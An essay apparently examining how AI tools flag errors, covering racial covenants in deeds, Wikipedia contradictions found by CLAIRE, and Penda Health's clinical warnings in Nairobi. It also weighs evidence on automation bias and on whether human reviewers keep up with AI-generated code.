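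Finding no covenants in a sample of *n* pages would not settle the matter either, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 10,000 pages that is 0.03%, or about 2,200 missed covenants. To show with the same confidence that the model missed fewer than 86, which would mean a recall of about 99%, the staff would have to read around 250,000 pages without finding a covenant. At a minute per page, that would take nearly 4,200 hours and cost about $67,000 at the minimum wage.

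A county can save much of that work by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. It could divide the unflagged pages into groups, such as barely legible scans, pages from the 1920s and 1930s, and pages that matched a keyword search but were rejected by the model. The staff would estimate the number of misses in each group and add up the estimates. Planting covenants in clean pages would be quicker, but it would measure recall only for the wordings the testers thought of.

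The two employees who read 89,000 pages in 2022 found a covenant on about one page in 220, while the model found one on about one page in 840. The employees may simply have read deeds from the decades when covenants were most common. Another test would be to run the model on the same pages and see how many of their 400 covenants it misses. The model might also find some that they overlooked, because people tire after reading thousands of deeds, and it did find covenants that human reviewers had missed.

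### Searches by other governments

The researchers have since worked with San Francisco, Yolo County and a project at the University of Nevada, Reno, and found that the model needed no further training for the new records. In March 2026 Yolo County reported that it had modified 1,172 documents, affecting about 8,187 parcels of land, according to Davis Vanguard's *Yolo County Reports Progress Removing Discriminatory Language from Property Records* (2026). The county's lawyers reviewed each document. The total doesn't show how many the model found. *Racist language may still lurk in your property documents* (Guzman-Lopez, 2026) reports that California's counties had still not finished by October.

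San Francisco also used AI to search its own laws. The city's codes and resolutions contain nearly 16 million words, and over the decades they have come to require many reports from city departments. A policy brief (Stanford RegLab, 2025) describes STARA, a tool that the Stanford group behind the deeds project built to search laws for provisions of a given kind. STARA listed the required reports, and the city's lawyers asked each department which ones were obsolete or redundant.

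In June 2025 San Francisco's City Attorney proposed deleting or consolidating 174 reports, 36% of those the city had the power to change (City Attorney's Office, *City Attorney Introduces Legislation to Modernize Municipal Code with Technology*). The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, passed the resulting ordinance seven to four in July 2026 (Mission Local, 2026).

Anyone can confirm that a law requires a report by reading the relevant section, but whether the city still needs the report is a political question. Some of the reports belonged to departments that no longer exist, but the ordinance also cut reports that departments still produced, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Supervisor Myrna Melgar supported the aim but asked whether the city should stop tracking equal pay for women, according to an earlier Mission Local article (2026). She voted against the ordinance.

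Opponents also objected that the ordinance, at 362 pages, was too long for a single vote. STARA had made it easy to find provisions to cut, but the supervisors and the public still had to judge every one of them at the same time.

### Searching Wikipedia for contradictions

A racial covenant can be found by reading the page that contains it, but finding a contradiction requires comparing at least two statements, which may be in different articles. English Wikipedia contains roughly 2.4 billion separate facts, going by the estimates in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025). That makes about three billion billion possible pairs, far too many to compare them all.

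Their system, CLAIRE, therefore starts with one fact and looks for passages that might conflict with it. It stores every passage, table and information box in Wikipedia with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so it can retrieve text on the same subject even when it is worded differently. A language model writes a search query, reads 15 passages and decides what to look for next, for up to ten steps. It can also look up how two people with the same name differ, or ask for an explanation of a technical term.

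An ordinary fact-checking program can stop once it finds a passage that supports a claim, but CLAIRE keeps searching because another article may contradict it. CLAIRE then scores the likelihood of a contradiction between 0 and 1 and shows the evidence to a person.

### A contradiction doesn't show which side is wrong

Wikipedia's article on the Brazilian architect Oscar Niemeyer said that Lúcio Costa was 29 when he received a commission in 1936 to design a new ministry building in Rio de Janeiro. But the article on Costa gave his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would have made him 33 or 34.

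At least one of these statements must be wrong, and it could be any of them. If the birth date and the year of the commission are right, Costa's age is wrong. If he was 29 in 1936, he was born in 1906 or 1907. If he was 29 and the birth date is right, he received the commission in 1931 or early 1932. The writer may also have meant Niemeyer's age, since the sentence is in the article about Niemeyer.

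The Costa article also dated the ministry building to 1936–43, which makes 1931 unlikely. To decide between the remaining possibilities, an editor would need a source outside Wikipedia, such as a birth record or a reliable biography. Counting how many articles agree is a poor substitute, because editors may have copied the same mistake from one article to another.

A contradiction is therefore a reason to investigate, like a failed consistency check in a set of accounts. The method also misses mistakes that appear only once, or in the same form everywhere, because they don't contradict anything else in the collection.

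### How many contradictions there are

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample, contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. The 99% confidence interval for all of English Wikipedia is 1.6% to 5.0%, or between 38 million and 122 million facts.

The researchers say that CLAIRE must have missed some inconsistent facts, so "at least 3.3%" of facts are inconsistent. But the sample may by chance have contained more contradictions than Wikipedia as a whole, so 1.6% is a safer minimum. Even that is far more than editors have marked. Bayer (2025), in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, reports that an earlier study, *WikiContradict*, found only around 1,200 articles with an editor's warning about a contradiction.

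CLAIRE's precision in the sample was 52%. It wrongly flagged 21 of the 677 other facts, a false-alarm rate of about 3%. That is three times the false-alarm rate in the million-page example, where only one finding in six was right. CLAIRE's precision is still higher because contradictions are about 16 times as common in Wikipedia as covenants are in that example.

At the same rate, CLAIRE would flag about 150 million facts in the whole encyclopedia. People paid by the researchers took an average of 6.5 minutes to judge each possible contradiction with CLAIRE's evidence in front of them. Judging all 150 million would take about 16 million hours, and editors would still have to work out which statement was wrong. Unlike Santa Clara's lawyers, who can finish their list, Wikipedia's volunteers would have to choose which findings to look at.

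### How well the scores separate real contradictions

Choosing would be easier if CLAIRE gave its highest scores to real contradictions. To test whether it does, the researchers built a set of 955 facts that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent. They took the facts from important articles, choosing ones that a simpler program had flagged as suspicious, so the set is harder than ordinary text and contains far more contradictions.

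On the test half of this set, CLAIRE had a 75.1% chance of scoring a randomly chosen inconsistent fact higher than a randomly chosen consistent one (a measure called AUROC). Guessing would give 50%. When CLAIRE had to label each fact consistent or inconsistent, it was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 59% for labeling every fact consistent.

Many of CLAIRE's mistakes came from differences that an informed reader would accept. For example, one article said the five-cent subway fare of 1904 was worth $2 in 2023 money, and another gave $1.70, which could be the same figure before rounding. CLAIRE also confused people with the same name, compared facts from different periods, and treated disagreements among scholars as errors.

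These results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may do better. But even a capable model needs a rule for how much rounding is acceptable. The researchers had to write guidelines on such cases for their human judges too.

### What editors found with help from AI

The researchers also built CLAIRE into a browser extension that highlights suspicious statements and links to the evidence. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with the extension and 30 minutes on another without it, when they could use search engines and chatbots. On average, they found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with the extension, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident.

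The study had only eight participants, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions. In an ordinary article, the editors would have found fewer contradictions and spent more time on false positives, which were among their main complaints. The comparison is still useful because the editors had other tools, including AI, in the half hour without CLAIRE. It suggests that finding the conflicting passage is a large part of the work. According to Bayer, the extension did not seem to be publicly available by December 2025.

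Tilman Bayer, a Wikipedia editor, has tried a simpler approach. Every day for a month from 5 October 2025, he asked ChatGPT 5 to find an error in that day's featured article, which Wikipedia's editors consider among their best. It found at least one error that he considered valid in 28 of the 31 articles (Bayer, 2025, *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*). It reported 56 possible errors in all, and he confirmed 38, a precision of 68%. He had corrected 35 of the errors by the time he wrote up the results.

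The precision is higher than CLAIRE's, but one person judged the findings, and ChatGPT could choose which error to report, while CLAIRE had to assess randomly chosen facts. Bayer also kept the findings to fewer than two a day, so he could check them all himself and correct the articles straight away.

Errors last longer when nobody is responsible for fixing them. CLAIRE's designers used the French dukedom of Châtellerault as an example in their paper. Wikipedia dated the dukedom's creation to 1515 in one place and 1492 in another, and they concluded that 1492 was wrong. The mistake was still there when Bayer reviewed the paper. He also summarises a study by Haohan Shi and colleagues of Wikipedia articles that cite retracted research papers. A program called RetractionBot already marks such citations for editors, but an editor has to rewrite the text that relied on the retracted paper. The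 problematic citations in the study had lasted for a median of 3.7 years.

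## How well people act on what the AI flags

Lawyers in Santa Clara County, maintainers at curl and specialists at GiveWell all have the final say on what an AI reports. This works only if they reject the AI's mistakes and act on its correct findings. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to AI warnings during ordinary visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi.

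Penda Health runs the clinics. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who treat almost every kind of illness after three years of academic training and a one-year internship. OpenAI funded the study, and staff from both organisations wrote the paper.

### Green, yellow and red warnings

Penda's first LLM tool, introduced in February 2024, reviewed a patient's record when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team checked 100 of the tool's responses, gave 85 of them one of the top two scores on a five-point scale, and found none harmful. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

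The version in the study, AI Consult, runs automatically. When a clinician leaves a field such as diagnosis or medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o with a summary of the relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

- Green means no concern, and the clinician sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open the message.
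- Red means a threat to the patient's safety. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits the AI tool and says she would have missed the defect on any other day.

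Penda randomly chose about half of the clinicians in each clinic to have AI Consult, which put 57 in the group with the tool and 49 in the group without it. For the group without it, the software ran in "shadow mode", which recorded the warnings but didn't show them. The two groups' visits add up to 39,579, although the abstract gives 39,849.

A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They didn't know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about AI. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

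| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The percentages are relative. Avoiding one treatment error in every 14 visits lowers the error rate by about seven percentage points, from roughly 57% of visits to 50%. Physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits handled by clinicians who had the tool.

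A green tick was only weak evidence that a visit was free of errors. Physicians still found an error in 34% of visits when the model's final response on treatment was green, compared with 68% when it was red.

The warnings also lengthened visits, from a median of 13.0 minutes without AI Consult to 16.4 with it. At 3.4 extra minutes per visit, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, though they also avoided other kinds of error in that time.

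When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. The raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreement probably made the difference between the groups less clear rather than creating it. A more serious problem is that they judged the notes, not the care itself. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing notes of about 600 characters, against 490 for the others, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the treatment.

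### Getting clinicians to heed the warnings

In the first month, when clinicians had received initial training but no coaching, diagnostic errors were only 6% lower with the tool and treatment errors 4% lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, both in the group that could see the warnings and in the group that couldn't.

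Penda's staff reviewed the red warnings, found them generally sound, and tried to change clinicians' habits. At each clinic, a colleague who used the tool well coached the others. Penda also told clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. Many clinicians were surprised by this. Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, so that a warning about a drug would appear before the patient collected it.

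The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool also made fewer mistakes before any warning appeared. The share of visits in which the first response in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35% in their group and didn't fall in the comparison group.

Coaching probably explains much of this, but the study can't separate its effect from that of other changes. During the first month, Penda also sped up the software and adjusted the warnings, and clinicians gained practice. Penda could have measured the effect of coaching by giving it to only half of the clinicians who had the tool.

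In the first month, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued red warnings that recommended giving oxygen. Red warnings did not appear reliably at that stage, which may have contributed to the death, but Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician saw the warnings.

### What happened to the patients

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, and fewer than 40% answered. Of those who did, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians had found treatment errors in about half of the visits, so most of those errors can't have kept patients from feeling better within eight days.

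*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) tested almost the same tool in a larger trial of patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

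After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped modestly or not at all. Before adjustment, failure was more common with the tool. The two results probably differ because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other.

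NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports the more favourable result in its headline. Experts who read 2,000 records rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. But the trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or the treatment of high blood pressure, so the notes may again have improved more than the patients' care.

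The trial's review of 1,000 red warnings helps to explain why the benefit was small. Experts judged 92% of the warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in 28%. Failing to act fully on good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice. Penda added no incentives to use the tool during the trial.

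Even so, the tool may pay for itself. Model fees were four cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was about 15 cents per patient lower with the tool. These figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. People can also make the opposite mistake, which doctors call alert fatigue, and start dismissing all warnings, including correct ones, after seeing many that are false or trivial.

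The break-even rule assumed a perfect reviewer. Suppose instead that she accepts a share *a* of the real errors and a share *b* of the false positives, and that acting on a false positive costs *F*. The average value of a finding, before the cost of the scan, is then

*paV* − (1 − *p*)*bF* − *c*.

In a hypothetical example, a tool has 30% precision, each confirmed error is worth $1,000, and each check costs $36. If the reviewer accepts every real error and no false positives (*a* = 1, *b* = 0), each finding is worth $264 on average. If she accepts only 60% of the real errors and 20% of the false positives, and each false positive she accepts costs $1,000, the average falls to $4.

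Automation bias raises both *a* and *b*, and alert fatigue lowers both. A reviewer who approves or rejects everything contributes nothing to accuracy. Her checking is useful only if *a* is well above *b*.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, designed a randomised trial to measure automation bias among physicians in Pakistan. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

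*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given AI advice without errors averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with errors in half the cases averaged 73.3%. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the second group scored about 23 points lower on the cases with errors.

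Some of that gap comes from losing helpful advice rather than from automation bias. Suppose physicians without AI would have scored 75% on the altered cases, while those with correct advice scored 85% and those with wrong advice 62%. Ten points of the gap would then come from losing helpful advice and 13 from being misled. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the two effects. It does show that wrong recommendations lowered scores even though the physicians had 20 hours of training and were free to ignore the advice.

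### When a person and an AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, contrary to what many organisations assume. According to MIT Sloan, pairing them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and when the task was to create something.

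This standard is demanding because a person working with an AI can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. The Penda studies compared clinicians with and without the tool, but didn't test GPT-4o treating patients alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used the easier comparison with unaided people, and access to a model still didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

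A small calculation shows how a pair can do worse than its better member. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a person in 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 72% of cases, only the AI in 18%, only the person in 8%, and neither in 2%. If the person picks the right answer in a share *g* of the 26% of cases where exactly one of them is right, the pair is right in

72% + *g* × 26%

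of cases. Choosing at random gives 85%, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, she has to side with the right answer in more than 69% of those cases. A person who can't tell when the AI is wrong would do better to accept its answer every time.

Human review helps most when the reviewer knows something the tool doesn't. GiveWell's specialists know how their spreadsheets work, and curl's maintainers know how other programs use their library. A reviewer without such knowledge may make the results worse by overruling the tool. An organisation may still need a reviewer because somebody has to be accountable for the decision.

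Pairing people with AI worked better in an early OpenAI experiment. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes models called CriticGPT, which were trained to point out problems in code that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI wanted to help the people whose ratings it used to train its models, because they were missing mistakes. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and raters preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors.

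The critics also invented bugs, which could lead contractors to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. They could check a claimed bug against the code, whereas a physician working from a written case can't re-examine the patient.

### When there is too much to review

A reviewer's accuracy also depends on how much time she has. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, and by then it was labeling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

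The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
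| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total also grew, the change is larger than it looks from the percentages. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with written comments rose from 39 to about 65. People did more careful reviewing than before, but not nearly enough to keep up with the growth in pull requests.

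The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled, which suggests that she had no time to examine the extra ones closely. Some of these approvals may still have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or the lost human reviews had found few bugs. But these measures include only problems that somebody noticed and acted on soon afterwards, and some of the flaws in Firefox went unnoticed for 15 or 20 years.

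The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its output probably grew more than most companies' would. Results from open-source projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that share held steady. The review rate for AI pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower.

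Weighting the results by contributor removes that gap, so a few prolific people probably account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", who run many AI agents, fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference comes from who these people are and where they work.

When people write code with AI, the least experienced contributors may get the least scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compares pull requests written with and without AI. Most of the AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. Reviewers approved AI-assisted pull requests faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. This pattern was reversed for pull requests written without AI. Contributors who don't know a project well are also the least likely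 to spot an AI's mistakes themselves.

All this affects *c*, the cost of a check in the break-even rule. A team can halve *c* by giving reviewers half as much time, but they will then miss more real errors and approve more false alarms. That lowers *a* and raises *b*, and neither change shows up in a budget.

### Designs that help the reviewer

One way to reduce automation bias is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In AI Consult, the clinician enters a diagnosis before seeing the model's comments. The share of visits that began with a red warning fell, which suggests that clinicians kept thinking for themselves and even improved. But this evidence is indirect, because Penda never compared this order with showing the advice first. Repeating the trial in Pakistan with half of the physicians writing down a diagnosis before they open the recommendation could test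 this directly.

Advice can also come too late. In early tests, Penda considered running the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing it. The best time seems to be after the clinician has formed a view but before she has committed to it in front of someone else. In code or document review, forming a view first means reading the passage without help, so it makes most sense for findings where a wrong decision would have serious consequences.

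There is better evidence for showing the reasons behind a finding. *llm reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which 101 American radiologists each reviewed 20 real cases with CT or MRI images and advice from a model. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most. A list of possible diagnoses, which gives a reader little with which to test each one, made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

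The reasons an AI gives for a flag can also mislead reviewers, because models write fluent arguments for false claims. It is safer to show evidence that reviewers can check themselves, such as a failing test, the exact sentence in a source or a box around the relevant clause in a scanned deed. Wikipedia editors found contradictions faster with a tool that linked to the conflicting passages.

Penda's experience supports limiting the number of warnings, though the evidence is observational. In early tests, red warnings appeared too often for missing details of a patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold but kept the warning for missing vital signs. Because of another fault, acknowledging one red warning triggered the next. Clinicians still complained about some warnings after these changes. One received red warnings for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was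 vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

A shorter list can lead to more corrections even if it contains fewer real errors. Suppose a tool shows 20 findings, of which 10 are real errors, and the reviewer acts on 90% of the real ones. She corrects nine errors. A more sensitive setting shows 60 findings, of which 18 are real errors, but she loses patience and acts on only 40% of the real ones. She corrects about seven, and has three times as much to read. Penda's yellow warnings are a compromise, because they keep less certain findings available without interrupting anyone.

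An organisation can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors among the findings, as the trial in Pakistan did to measure reliance. If a reviewer rejects all of 30 planted false findings, the organisation can be 95% confident that her true rate of accepting false findings, *b*, is below 10%. At ten minutes per finding and $72 an hour, that test costs $360. The organisation can measure *a* in the same way by planting real errors that the team has already confirmed.

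None of these studies tested whether planting false findings makes reviewers more careful. Penda's clinicians did improve after they saw how often they left warnings unresolved, so telling reviewers their scores may help. The planted findings need a hidden label so the team can remove them before anyone applies a fix to correct code or text.
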